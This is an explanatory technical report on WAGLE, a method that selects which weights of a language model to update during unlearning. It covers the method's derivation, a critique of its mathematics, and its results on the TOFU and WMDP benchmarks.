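# WAGLE: choosing which weights to change when a language model is made to forget

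## What is WAGLE, and what problem was it meant to solve?

WAGLE, short for weight attribution-guided LLM unlearning, is a method for making a large language model (LLM) forget chosen material by changing only some of its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its output. It scores each weight by its estimated influence on forgetting. An existing unlearning method then updates the top-scoring weights, typically 80 to 95 percent of all weights, and leaves the rest unchanged. Jinghan Jia, Jiancheng Liu, Yihua Zhang, Parikshit Ram, Nathalie Baracaldo and Sijia Liu, from Michigan State University and IBM Research, published the method at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024.

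Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps everything else. A developer might do this because a private person invokes the right to be forgotten under European data law, because a publisher objects to a model that recites its novels, or to avoid releasing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. IBM Research describes WAGLE as combining two fields that had developed separately, unlearning and attribution. Attribution means finding the components of a network responsible for a particular behaviour.

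### Forgetting without retraining

The cleanest way to make a model forget is to delete the unwanted data and train a new model from scratch. The new model has never seen the data, so researchers treat it as the standard that faster methods should approach. But retraining is slow. Even for a small image classifier, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, timed retraining at 43 minutes and their own approximate method at under three. A language model trains on trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), and a company facing a stream of deletion requests would have to retrain for each one. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, add that nobody knows exactly what a web corpus of that size contains, so it is hard to say which documents to remove.

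Approximate methods start from the finished model and train it a little further. They need two collections of text, a forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$ whose influence should go and a retain set $\mathcal{D}_r$ on which performance should survive. The standard objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta;\mathcal{D}_f)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta;\mathcal{D}_r),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has forgotten the first set. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss, low when the model predicts the text of the second set well. The number $\lambda$ fixes how much forgetting is worth a given loss of performance; Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, set it to 1 in nearly all their runs. In dense unlearning, the usual practice, every weight may move.

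Unlearning methods differ mainly in the forget loss. WAGLE is added to three of these methods, so it shares many of their strengths and weaknesses.

### Three forget losses

GradDiff (gradient difference) runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. Training normally lowers $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. GradDiff flips the sign:

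$$\ell_f^{\text{GradDiff}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

Minimising this drives the probability of the forget text towards zero. The step is usually called gradient ascent, because it increases the original loss. But the logarithm has no lower bound, so the forget loss can keep falling indefinitely. Cutting the probability from 1 to 0.001 lowers the loss by about 6.9, and cutting it from 0.001 to 0.000001 lowers it by another 6.9, although for any practical purpose the text was already gone. The updates therefore continue at full strength, and they change weights that the model also uses for grammar, arithmetic and its other abilities.

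Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, named the outcome catastrophic collapse. When they ran gradient ascent alone on a benchmark of invented authors, general performance soon dropped to zero and the model began to produce gibberish. Forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, because they scored it by similarity to a retrained model, which gives fluent, wrong answers about people absent from its training data. Adding a retain loss, as GradDiff does, did not solve the problem. On the smallest forgetting task, both versions peaked at the sixth update and then declined sharply, and on the larger tasks they also collapsed after an early peak. One can stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no discernible pattern in when to stop.

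Their remedy was NPO (negative preference optimization). It comes from direct preference optimization, a common way of tuning a model on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. NPO treats each forget text as the rejected answer and drops the preferred answer from the formula, which leaves

$$\ell_f^{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

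Here $r$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how soon the loss levels off. The ratio starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets. Because the ratio cannot fall below zero, the loss can't either.

The gradient makes the mechanism plainer. For each forget example it is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a factor

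$$W_\theta(x,y)=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y|x)^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^\beta}.$$

At the start the factor is 1, so NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. With $\beta=1$, the factor falls to about 0.18 when the probability of the text is a tenth of its original value, and to about 0.02 at a hundredth, so an example that the model has already forgotten nearly stops contributing. With $\beta=0.1$ the factor falls much more slowly and is still about 0.89 at a tenth. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

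For logistic regression, a far simpler model than an LLM, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves it only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The proof also assumes that the forget examples hardly overlap. Their language-model experiments were consistent with this result. When the task was to forget a tenth of the invented authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that forgot to a meaningful degree while largely preserving general performance. But NPO still moves the model away from its starting point, and in the WAGLE experiments it was the most aggressive of the three methods and damaged other abilities the most.

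PO (preference optimization) takes another route and teaches the model a replacement answer. Its forget loss is

$$\ell_f^{\text{PO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}|x)\right],$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is a refusal such as "I have no knowledge on that subject." This is the ordinary training loss with the answers swapped. It has a floor at zero, which the model reaches when it refuses with certainty, and there is no incentive to go on wrecking anything after that. The true answer becomes less likely only because the refusal takes up the probability. Whether the knowledge has gone, or the model has merely learned to decline, is then hard to tell from its answers, a worry that Maini and colleagues raise about any model that abstains. Refusals can also spread: Zhang and colleagues saw models trained in this way profess ignorance in reply to commonsense questions.

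### What the two main benchmarks contain

For the benchmark TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, or 4,000 pairs in total. They specified each author's birthplace, genre, parents' professions and other attributes because, in a first attempt, GPT-4 had most of the authors born in the 1970s, disproportionately in August, and often used the words "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles. A model is first trained on all 200 authors, then made to forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of them. The WAGLE experiments use the 10 percent version, with 20 authors and 400 questions to forget, on a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights.

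Because the authors are fictitious, the experimenter knows the model's only source of information about them, and retraining without the forget set takes little enough compute to provide a true reference. Three further sets of questions test for damage at increasing distance from the target: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

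WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge that a model picked up in its original training. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, written by specialists at a cost of more than $200,000. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25 percent. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics, but not the dangerous knowledge itself, on the theory that a model that cannot answer them probably lacks that knowledge too. Li and colleagues' one check on this theory used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. The models they tested scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

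The model does not see the WMDP questions during unlearning. Its forget set is running text from biology papers and documents on the code-sharing site GitHub, which rules out PO, because PO needs questions that the model can refuse to answer. General ability is measured with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. In tests by Li and colleagues, Zephyr-7B, the model used in the WAGLE experiments, initially scored 65.5 percent on biology, 42.9 on cybersecurity and 58.5 on MMLU. Ideal unlearning would lower the first two scores to 25 and leave the third unchanged. Nobody has a retrained Zephyr to compare with, so success means low scores on WMDP and high scores on MMLU, which is a weaker notion of forgetting than TOFU allows. Recent work, such as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), still pairs WMDP with MMLU and includes Zephyr-7B among its models.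 *WAGLE* also includes two smaller tasks, removing text from the Harry Potter novels and reducing toxic replies.

### The case for choosing weights

None of the three forget losses restricts which weights change. The retain loss helps protect other abilities, but only those the retain set exercises. Freezing the weights that have little to do with the target might also protect abilities the retain set misses. WAGLE follows earlier work by the same group that tried versions of this idea on image models.

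The first version used pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually to make it smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) pruned an image classifier and then applied standard unlearning methods to it. They derived an upper bound on the distance between a network unlearned by gradient ascent and a retrained one, and showed that the bound shrinks as more weights are removed. In practice, pruning also helped other methods. Further training on the remaining data barely makes a full network forget anything, but it worked far better on a network with 90 percent of its weights removed. Accuracy began to suffer at 99 percent. Another drawback is that anyone who wants the unlearned model has to accept a pruned one.

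Fan and colleagues kept all the weights but updated only some of them. Their method, SalUn, computes the gradient of the forget loss for every weight and in its standard form updates the half with the largest gradients, because changing these should affect forgetting most directly. When the task was to forget a random tenth of the training images, SalUn differed from retraining by an average of 1.15 percentage points across four accuracy measures, compared with 2.26 for the next-best existing method. They also tried a random mask on an image generator (a mask is a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights may change). The generator then produced noise for the forgotten class and poorer pictures of other things, which suggests that the choice of weights mattered and not only the number. However, that comparison relies on sample pictures from a small generator. SalUn also selects weights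 only by their effect on the forget set, so it may change weights that are just as important to everything else.

For language models, an off-the-shelf way of ranking weights already existed. Wanda, the pruning method of Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, scores each weight by its absolute size times the typical strength of the signal that reaches it:

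$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2.$$

$W_{ij}$ is the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the norm of that input over a sample of text. A weight of 0.1 on an input with norm 50 outranks a weight of 1 on an input with norm 1 because it contributes five times as much to the output. Wanda compares the weights that feed each output and removes those with the lowest scores. Removing half the weights lowered the largest original LLaMA model's average accuracy on seven tasks by 0.3 points, and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2's by about 3.5.

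*WAGLE* tested whether the weights that Wanda identifies as important to a model's abilities are also the right ones to update in unlearning. Jia and colleagues applied NPO only to the weights that Wanda would keep, and the model forgot much less as the share of updated weights fell. They interpret this as evidence that Wanda picks the wrong weights for unlearning. Its score measures a weight's importance to the model's general performance and has no term for the forget set. Forgetting could also have decreased because fewer weights were updated, regardless of which ones. Distinguishing these explanations requires a comparison with random masks of equal size.

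Jia and colleagues set out to find which weights, when updated, help a model forget without harming its other abilities. They concluded that unlearning needs its own ranking of weights, based on both the forget loss and the retain loss.

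## How does WAGLE decide which weights to change?

Jia and colleagues imagine multiplying one of the model's weights by a number close to 1, then readjusting the weights so that the model still does as well as possible on the retain set. If this changes the forget loss a lot, unlearning should be allowed to update that weight. Running this experiment separately for each of seven billion weights would be impractical, so they derive a formula that estimates all the results at once from two gradients.

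### Two nested problems

Let $\epsilon$ be a list of multipliers, one per weight, and let $\epsilon\odot\theta$ be the model in which weight $i$ has the value $\epsilon_i\theta_i$. If every multiplier is 1, the model stays as it was. Setting $\epsilon_i$ to 0 removes weight $i$, as pruning does. The thought experiment then becomes a bi-level optimization problem, in which one objective depends on the solution of a second problem:

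$$\text{upper level:}\quad \ell_f(\epsilon\odot\theta^*(\epsilon))-\ell_f(\theta^*(\mathbf{1})),$$

$$\text{lower level:}\quad \theta^*(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\ell_r(\epsilon\odot\theta).$$

The lower level holds the multipliers fixed and finds the weights that minimise the retain loss. The upper level measures how much the forget loss has changed after that readjustment. The derivation assumes that the original model already minimises the retain loss, so the lower-level solution with all multipliers at 1 is the original model, $\theta^*(\mathbf{1})=\theta_o$.

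### From the two problems to a score

The derivation takes a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the upper-level quantity by its slope at $\epsilon=\mathbf{1}$. A multiplier affects the forget loss directly, by scaling its weight, and indirectly, through the readjustment at the lower level. The slope therefore has two parts:

$$\ell_f(\epsilon\odot\theta^*(\epsilon))-\ell_f(\theta_o)\approx(\epsilon-\mathbf{1})^\top\left[\mathrm{diag}(\theta_o)+\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}\right]g_f.$$

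Here $g_f$ is the gradient of the forget loss at the original weights, and $\mathrm{diag}(\theta_o)$ is a matrix with those weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The unknown part is $d\theta^*/d\epsilon$, the implicit gradient, which describes how the lower-level solution moves when the multipliers change. There is a standard way to find it without solving the lower level again. At a minimum the gradient of the retain loss with respect to $\theta$ is zero, and it has to stay zero as the solution follows the multipliers. Differentiating that condition gives

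$$C+\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}H=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}=-C\,H^{-1}.$$

$H$ is the Hessian of the retain loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the loss's curvature. $C$ is the cross-derivative, which describes how the gradient with respect to the weights changes with the multipliers. Gould, Fernando and colleagues prove this result in *On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization* (2016) and point out that it holds at any stationary point, not only at a minimum.

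For a model with seven billion weights, $H$ has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, too many to store or invert. Jia and colleagues replace it with $\gamma I$, a matrix with the same positive number $\gamma$ everywhere on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This treats the retain loss as equally curved in the direction of every weight and ignores interactions between weights. (Their appendix writes $\frac{1}{\gamma}I$ at this step, but the formula that follows matches the $\gamma I$ of the main text.) For the cross-derivative they use $C=\mathrm{diag}(g_r)$, where $g_r$ is the gradient of the retain loss. The implicit gradient is then $-\frac{1}{\gamma}\mathrm{diag}(g_r)$.

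To get a score for weight $i$, they set its multiplier to $1+\mu$ and leave the others at 1. They drop a term in $\mu^2$, since $\mu$ is small, and the common factor $\mu$, since it doesn't affect the ranking. What remains is

$$S_i\;\propto\;\theta_i\,g_{f,i}\;-\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\,g_{r,i}\,g_{f,i}.$$

### What the two terms measure

The product $\theta_i g_{f,i}$ is the score of an older pruning method, SNIP (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018), applied to the forget loss. SNIP removes connections from a network before training. It attaches a multiplier to each connection and computes how fast the loss changes as that multiplier alone moves away from 1. It then ranks connections by the magnitude of this derivative, on the reasoning that a connection with a strong effect in either direction is worth keeping for training. The SNIP score measures the effect of changing a weight by a small percentage,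 whereas a plain gradient, like the one SalUn uses, measures the effect of adding a small amount to it, so large weights count for more in SNIP.

Lee and colleagues designed their score for randomly initialised networks and recommended controlling the size of the initial weights so that differences in scale would not distort it. WAGLE computes the score on a fully trained model, without that safeguard.

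The other product, $\frac{1}{\gamma}g_{r,i}g_{f,i}$, brings in the retain set. A single step of gradient descent on the retain loss, with learning rate $1/\gamma$, would move weight $i$ by $-g_{r,i}/\gamma$. That move would change the forget loss by about $-\frac{1}{\gamma}g_{r,i}g_{f,i}$, so this retain term can be read as the approximate reduction in forget loss. The move helps with both aims if the two gradients have the same sign, but it hinders forgetting if they have opposite signs.

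A worked example with two invented weights shows how much depends on $\gamma$.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value, $\theta$ | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Forget gradient, $g_f$ | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Retain gradient, $g_r$ | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| SNIP term, $\theta g_f$ | 0.0001 | 0.000002 |
| Score with $\gamma=10^4$ | 0.0001 | 0.000002 |
| Score with $\gamma=10^{-6}$ | −0.0199 | −0.2 |

With $\gamma=10^4$, the retain term is negligible, and A ranks first because it is the larger weight. With $\gamma=10^{-6}$, the retain term is multiplied by a million and becomes much larger than the SNIP term. WAGLE ranks by magnitude, so B now ranks first, with about 0.2 to A's 0.02. The order of these two weights switches when $\gamma$ is around 0.002.

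Ranking by magnitude also ignores the sign of the score, so a weight on which forgetting and retaining conflict is as likely to be selected as one on which they agree. If B's retain gradient were −0.0001, for example, its score would be +0.2 and its rank would be the same, although the two aims would now push the weight in opposite directions.

A small $\gamma$ also makes the score favour weights that matter to both losses, and these are not obviously the weights one can change without harming other abilities. Suppose A's retain gradient were exactly zero. To a first approximation, a small change to A would then leave the retain loss unchanged and still help with forgetting, so A would seem ideal to change. But its score at $\gamma=10^{-6}$ would fall from about 0.02 to 0.0001.

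### How $\gamma$ is chosen

Jia and colleagues set $\gamma$ to $10^{-6}$ for TOFU and WMDP, $10^4$ for the Harry Potter task and $10^6$ for reducing toxicity. They interpret $\gamma$ as a rough estimate of the retain loss's curvature and suggest using the norm of the retain gradient as a guide. They recommend a small $\gamma$ when the retain set resembles the training data, because the model should already be near a minimum of the retain loss, where gradients are small. This fits TOFU, where the model has trained on the authors it should retain. They choose a large $\gamma$ for the Harry Potter and toxicity tasks, where the retain set is C4, a large collection of web text that they consider less representative. The rule doesn't obviously explain the small value for WMDP, whose retain set is also general text unrelated to the target.

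Jia and colleagues also varied $\gamma$ in experiments with PO. On TOFU, setting $\gamma$ equal to the gradient norm improved forgetting somewhat, and smaller values improved it further. On the Harry Potter task, large values worked best. They think this is because the task's retain set makes the gradient norm an unreliable estimate of curvature.

The chosen values of $\gamma$ span twelve orders of magnitude, so the same formula can select weights in quite different ways. For a weight of 0.01, the two terms are equal when the retain gradient is $0.01\gamma$. In the Harry Potter task, $\gamma=10^4$, so the gradient for that single weight would have to be 100, which is implausibly large. The retain set therefore hardly influences the ranking, and WAGLE is in effect SNIP applied to the forget loss. The same is true of the toxicity task. On TOFU and WMDP, $\gamma=10^{-6}$, so the terms are equal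 at a gradient of only $10^{-8}$. If the whole retain gradient had a norm of 1, a typical entry among seven billion would be about $10^{-5}$, a thousand times larger, so the retain term probably determines most of the ranking.

### From scores to an unlearned model

The rest of the procedure is short:

1. Compute the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss at the original weights.
2. Calculate $S_i$ for every weight and rank the weights by its absolute value.
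3. Choose a selection ratio, such as 80 percent, and build a mask $m$ that lets only the top 80 percent of weights change.
4. Run GradDiff, NPO or PO as usual with this mask.

Formally, the last step minimises the usual sum of forget and retain losses for a model with the weights

$$m\odot\theta+(\mathbf{1}-m)\odot\theta_o.$$

The frozen weights keep their original values and still contribute to every answer. The mask also stays fixed throughout unlearning, even though the gradients used to compute it change as soon as the model starts to forget.

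The scores are computed on the original model, where GradDiff and NPO have the same gradient, so these two methods give the same ranking of weights if each uses its own forget loss. PO can give a different ranking because its forget loss depends on the refusals it trains the model to produce.

### Does the derivation hold?

This report adds the following check, which isn't in *WAGLE*. Suppose that no multiplier is zero and that the retain loss has a unique minimum at the original weights. The lower level then undoes any rescaling, because it minimises $\ell_r(\epsilon\odot\theta)$ by setting $\theta_i=\theta_{o,i}/\epsilon_i$, which makes the product $\epsilon\odot\theta$ equal to the original weights. For example, after multiplying weight A by 1.1, the readjustment changes the underlying value from 0.05 to about 0.0455, and the model ends up with 0.05 as before. The forget loss therefore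 doesn't change, so the exact sensitivity is zero for every weight and the problem as posed gives no ranking.

The formula nevertheless gives nonzero scores, and the reason lies in the cross-derivative. Written out in full at $\epsilon=\mathbf{1}$, it is

$$C=\mathrm{diag}(g_r)+\mathrm{diag}(\theta_o)\,H.$$

WAGLE leaves out the part that contains the curvature. With that part included, the implicit gradient is

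$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}=-\mathrm{diag}(g_r)H^{-1}-\mathrm{diag}(\theta_o),$$

and its last term cancels the $\mathrm{diag}(\theta_o)$ in the Taylor expansion, which is where the SNIP term comes from. Approximating $H$ by $\gamma I$ makes no difference to this, provided one does so in both places. Only $-\frac{1}{\gamma}g_{r,i}g_{f,i}$ survives, and at a minimum of the retain loss $g_r$ is zero, so that vanishes too.

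Jia and colleagues take their simplified cross-derivative from an earlier pruning method by some of the same researchers. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Model Pruning via Bi-level Optimization*, used a similar pair of problems to choose which weights to remove from image classifiers. Their lower level, however, minimises

$$\ell(m\odot\theta)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2,$$

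where $m$ is the pruning mask and $\gamma$ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. They also assume that the Hessian of the loss itself is zero. Under that assumption the penalty supplies the only curvature, exactly $\gamma I$, and the curvature part of the cross-derivative disappears, so their algebra is consistent. WAGLE omits the penalty and reinterprets $\gamma$ as the curvature of the retain loss. It thus treats the same curvature as $\gamma$ in the Hessian and as zero in the cross-derivative.

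Even with the penalty restored, the retain term would not affect the ranking of the weights. At a minimum of the penalised loss, $g_{r,i}=-\gamma\theta_i$, so the formula reduces to $2\theta_i g_{f,i}$, which is twice the SNIP score and gives the same ranking. The assumption of zero curvature is also harder to defend for language models. The pruning paper calls it mild, partly because ReLU networks are piecewise linear, but Llama 2 uses a smooth activation function.

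Real models don't satisfy the conditions of the check exactly. A large network usually has many sets of weights with nearly the same retain loss, and the sensitivity then depends on which set the lower level selects, although one that undoes the rescaling is always available. The original model also does not minimise the retain loss, contrary to the derivation's assumption, so the retain gradient is not exactly zero and the retain term that WAGLE computes does contain information.

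Even with consistent algebra, a single number would describe curvature very coarsely. *GUARD* (2025), an unlearning method that scores forget examples instead of weights, also drops the inverse Hessian. Its analysis shows that this is exact when the inverse Hessian multiplies all the gradients involved by the same number, and otherwise introduces an error. It also notes that the loss at LLM checkpoints commonly curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, which no positive $\gamma$ can represent. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) studies influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a model, and reports that closer approximations to the Hessian consistently gave more faithful scores.

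WAGLE may still work. The SNIP term is a reasonable measure of sensitivity if one doesn't readjust the model, and the retain term can be interpreted separately as the effect of a gradient step. But the score is a heuristic, and the bi-level derivation gives little reason to prefer it to other plausible combinations of the same gradients. The case for it has to come from experiments, including comparisons with weights chosen at random. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that random weights did better than a modified version of WAGLE on TOFU.

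### Which weights WAGLE selects

Jia and colleagues found that the best selection ratio varied with the unlearning method, within the usual range of 80 to 95 percent. For a model with seven billion weights, that range leaves between 350 million and 1.4 billion frozen. WAGLE is thus closer to protecting a minority of weights than to finding a small region that stores the unwanted knowledge. Different masks also overlap heavily at such high ratios. A random mask covering 80 percent of the weights would on average include 80 percent of those that WAGLE selects.

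Freezing weights with low scores could make a difference even though, in the TOFU setting, these weights mostly have small gradients. The experiments use AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so weights with small gradients can move about as far as the others. Jia and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The paper examines where the selected weights are, using Llama 2 on TOFU with PO and a ratio of 80 percent. In the attention layers, WAGLE selected a larger share of the value and output matrices than of the query and key matrices. Roughly, the query and key matrices determine which parts of the preceding text the model draws on, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. WAGLE also favoured the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the blocks between attention layers that earlier research associates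 with stored facts. It selected most densely in the early to middle layers. Ranking weights by size alone produced a markedly different pattern.

Jia and colleagues call this pattern a model fingerprint of unlearning. It fits the earlier work on MLPs, but it comes from one model, one task and one selection ratio. With the small $\gamma$ used for TOFU, the pattern probably reflects mainly where the forget and retain gradients are both large, which need not be where the model stores its knowledge of the invented authors.

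### Running time and tuning

WAGLE took 4.2 minutes to compute its mask for TOFU, compared with about 30 minutes for the unlearning itself. Wanda's mask took 0.6 minutes, and a random mask took almost no time. WAGLE's mask requires only ordinary gradients and can be computed once, in advance. Freezing weights doesn't make unlearning faster. GradDiff took 30.2 minutes without a mask and 30.3 minutes with one.

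These times don't include the search for good settings. Jia and colleagues tuned the selection ratio for each task with a greedy search, which requires an unlearning run for each candidate ratio. Trying five ratios at half an hour each would take far longer than computing the mask. They acknowledge that no single ratio suits every method and task, and that they have no efficient way to find a suitable one automatically. They also say that WAGLE lacks a precise estimate of the Hessian's diagonal, which would make $\gamma$ easier to set.

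## How well does WAGLE work, and how does it compare with other methods?

In *WAGLE*, adding the mask to an existing unlearning method raised average unlearning efficacy in all five comparisons with dense unlearning, which updates all the weights, on TOFU and WMDP, but by at most about three points out of 100. The mask helped more with preserving the model's other abilities. On WMDP, accuracy on the general test MMLU was 11 to 13 points higher than after dense unlearning. Other researchers have since found smaller benefits, and on some tests WAGLE did worse than dense unlearning.

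Jia and colleagues compared WAGLE with dense unlearning and with three other masks: a random one, a magnitude mask that selects the largest weights, and Wanda's. They also tried LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices.

### Results on TOFU

For TOFU, unlearning efficacy is the average of four scores between 0 and 1, where a higher score is supposed to mean more forgetting. The first is the share of forget-set questions that the model gets wrong. The second is one minus ROUGE-L recall, where ROUGE-L recall is the share of the true answer's wording that the model reproduces in order. The third comes from a membership inference attack, which uses the model's probabilities to guess whether the forget text was in the training data. This score rises as the text looks less like training data. The fourth, forget quality, compares how the model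 treats forgotten and retained authors. Utility is the average of accuracy and ROUGE-L recall on the retained authors, real authors and general facts.

| Weights updated | GradDiff efficacy | GradDiff utility | NPO efficacy | NPO utility | PO efficacy | PO utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (dense) | 0.5164 | 0.8118 | 0.9581 | 0.5616 | 0.7229 | 0.8894 |
| Random mask | 0.4952 | 0.8085 | 0.9548 | 0.4229 | 0.7188 | 0.8772 |
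| Magnitude mask | 0.2486 | 0.9017 | 0.2671 | 0.8957 | 0.5884 | 0.4731 |
| Wanda mask | 0.2753 | 0.8817 | 0.3294 | 0.8632 | 0.6633 | 0.7064 |
| LoRA | 0.3170 | 0.8664 | 0.9403 | 0.6798 | 0.7222 | 0.8671 |
| WAGLE | 0.5346 | 0.8127 | 0.9599 | 0.6189 | 0.7424 | 0.8940 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 0.2447 for efficacy and 0.9037 for utility.

WAGLE beat both dense unlearning and the random mask in every column. Its clearest gain over dense unlearning was in utility with NPO. Some other gains were tiny, such as 0.0018 in NPO efficacy and 0.0009 in GradDiff utility. Jia and colleagues report averages without any measure of spread, citing limited computing resources, so we can't tell whether such small differences exceed the variation between runs. (The number of runs is six in the table's caption but three in the main text.) That variation may be large, since with NPO the random mask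 reduced utility from 0.5616 to 0.4229 even though it changed fewer weights than dense unlearning.

The magnitude and Wanda masks preserved utility with GradDiff and NPO mainly because the model forgot so little. With GradDiff and the magnitude mask, efficacy was almost the same as before unlearning. That result is hard to interpret because the paper gives no selection ratios for these baselines. If the magnitude mask and WAGLE's each covered 80 percent of the weights, they would share at least three quarters of their selected weights, yet the model forgot far more with WAGLE's. LoRA was a stronger competitor to WAGLE when both were used with NPO. Its efficacy was about 0.02 lower than WAGLE's, and its utility was 0.06 higher.

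### Problems with the TOFU scores

With GradDiff, WAGLE's entire gain in efficacy came from forget quality, which rose from 0.4272 to 0.5267. The membership score barely changed, and the two scores based on the model's answers got slightly worse. With PO, forget quality also accounts for more than three quarters of the gain.

Jia and colleagues define forget quality as one minus the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether the truth ratios for the forgotten and retained authors have different distributions. The truth ratio compares the probability the model gives to false answers with the probability it gives to a correct one. The p-value is the probability of seeing at least as large a difference if the two distributions were the same.

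If the distributions were identical, the p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so forget quality would average about 0.5. Scores of 0.43 and 0.53 are therefore no statistical evidence that either GradDiff model treats the forgotten authors differently from the others, or that WAGLE's model does so more.

TOFU's own forget quality metric compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set, and gives a high score when their truth ratios are hard to tell apart. WAGLE's version doesn't make this comparison, so a model can get the top score by treating the forgotten authors as abnormally as possible. Researchers also can't compare its scores with TOFU scores in other papers.

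When asked how the public regards the books of an author they had been made to forget, the NPO models produced only unreadable characters, both with and without WAGLE. Both have a perfect forget quality of 1.0000 and score above 0.98 on the ROUGE-L measure. A retrained model would give a fluent wrong answer, which would probably share some words with the true one and so score lower on that measure. An observer can also tell from the unreadable characters that something has happened to the model's knowledge of this author.

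When asked about a retained author, the model trained with dense NPO mixed unreadable characters into its answer, while the model trained with NPO and WAGLE gave a mostly readable one, which is consistent with WAGLE's higher utility score. Jia and colleagues present the answer that the model trained with GradDiff and WAGLE gave about the forgotten author's books as a success, but it is a garbled sentence that still says the public appreciates their beautiful prose.

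### Results on WMDP

WMDP results are easier to interpret because all the questions are multiple choice. Jia and colleagues again measure efficacy as one minus accuracy. WAGLE raised average efficacy from 0.6563 to 0.6871 with GradDiff and from 0.6867 to 0.7028 with NPO. The table below converts their results for Zephyr-7B to percentages of correct answers. Random guessing would get 25 percent on each test.

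| Method | Biology (lower is better) | Cybersecurity (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9 | 44.0 | 58.2 |
| GradDiff, dense | 33.9 | 34.8 | 44.6 |
| GradDiff, LoRA | 30.7 | 33.7 | 43.5 |
| GradDiff, WAGLE | 32.2 | 30.4 | 55.3 |
| NPO, dense | 33.2 | 29.4 | 37.5 |
| NPO, LoRA | 53.1 | 39.6 | 52.5 |
| NPO, WAGLE | 30.2 | 29.2 | 50.3 |

Dense unlearning had already removed most of the model's lead over guessing on the hazardous subjects, so WAGLE had little room to improve forgetting. WAGLE made a much larger difference on the MMLU test, where dense NPO removed 62 percent of the model's lead over guessing and NPO with WAGLE removed 24 percent. With GradDiff, the loss was 41 percent for the dense version and 9 percent with WAGLE.

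These are the strongest results in the paper, but they don't show that WAGLE's ranking of weights is responsible. The researchers didn't test a random mask on WMDP, so freezing any 5 to 20 percent of the weights might have helped as much. The settings also differed. For dense NPO, the researchers multiplied the retain loss by $\lambda=4$ instead of the usual 1. A higher $\lambda$ should protect MMLU and weaken forgetting somewhat, so it probably doesn't explain dense NPO's low MMLU score, but it could explain part of WAGLE's small advantage in forgetting.

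### The missing comparison with RMU

Jia and colleagues also left out RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the method introduced together with WMDP. Unlike GradDiff and NPO, RMU works on the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. For each token $t$ of the hazardous text, its forget loss is

$$\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2,$$

where $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation vector at a chosen layer, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector. Training pushes the activations towards this large, meaningless vector, which later layers find hard to process. On ordinary text, the retain loss penalises any movement away from the original activations:

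$$\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_{\theta_o}(t)\rVert_2^2.$$

RMU updates weights in only three consecutive layers, out of Zephyr's 32. It too restricts which weights may change, but without scoring them individually.

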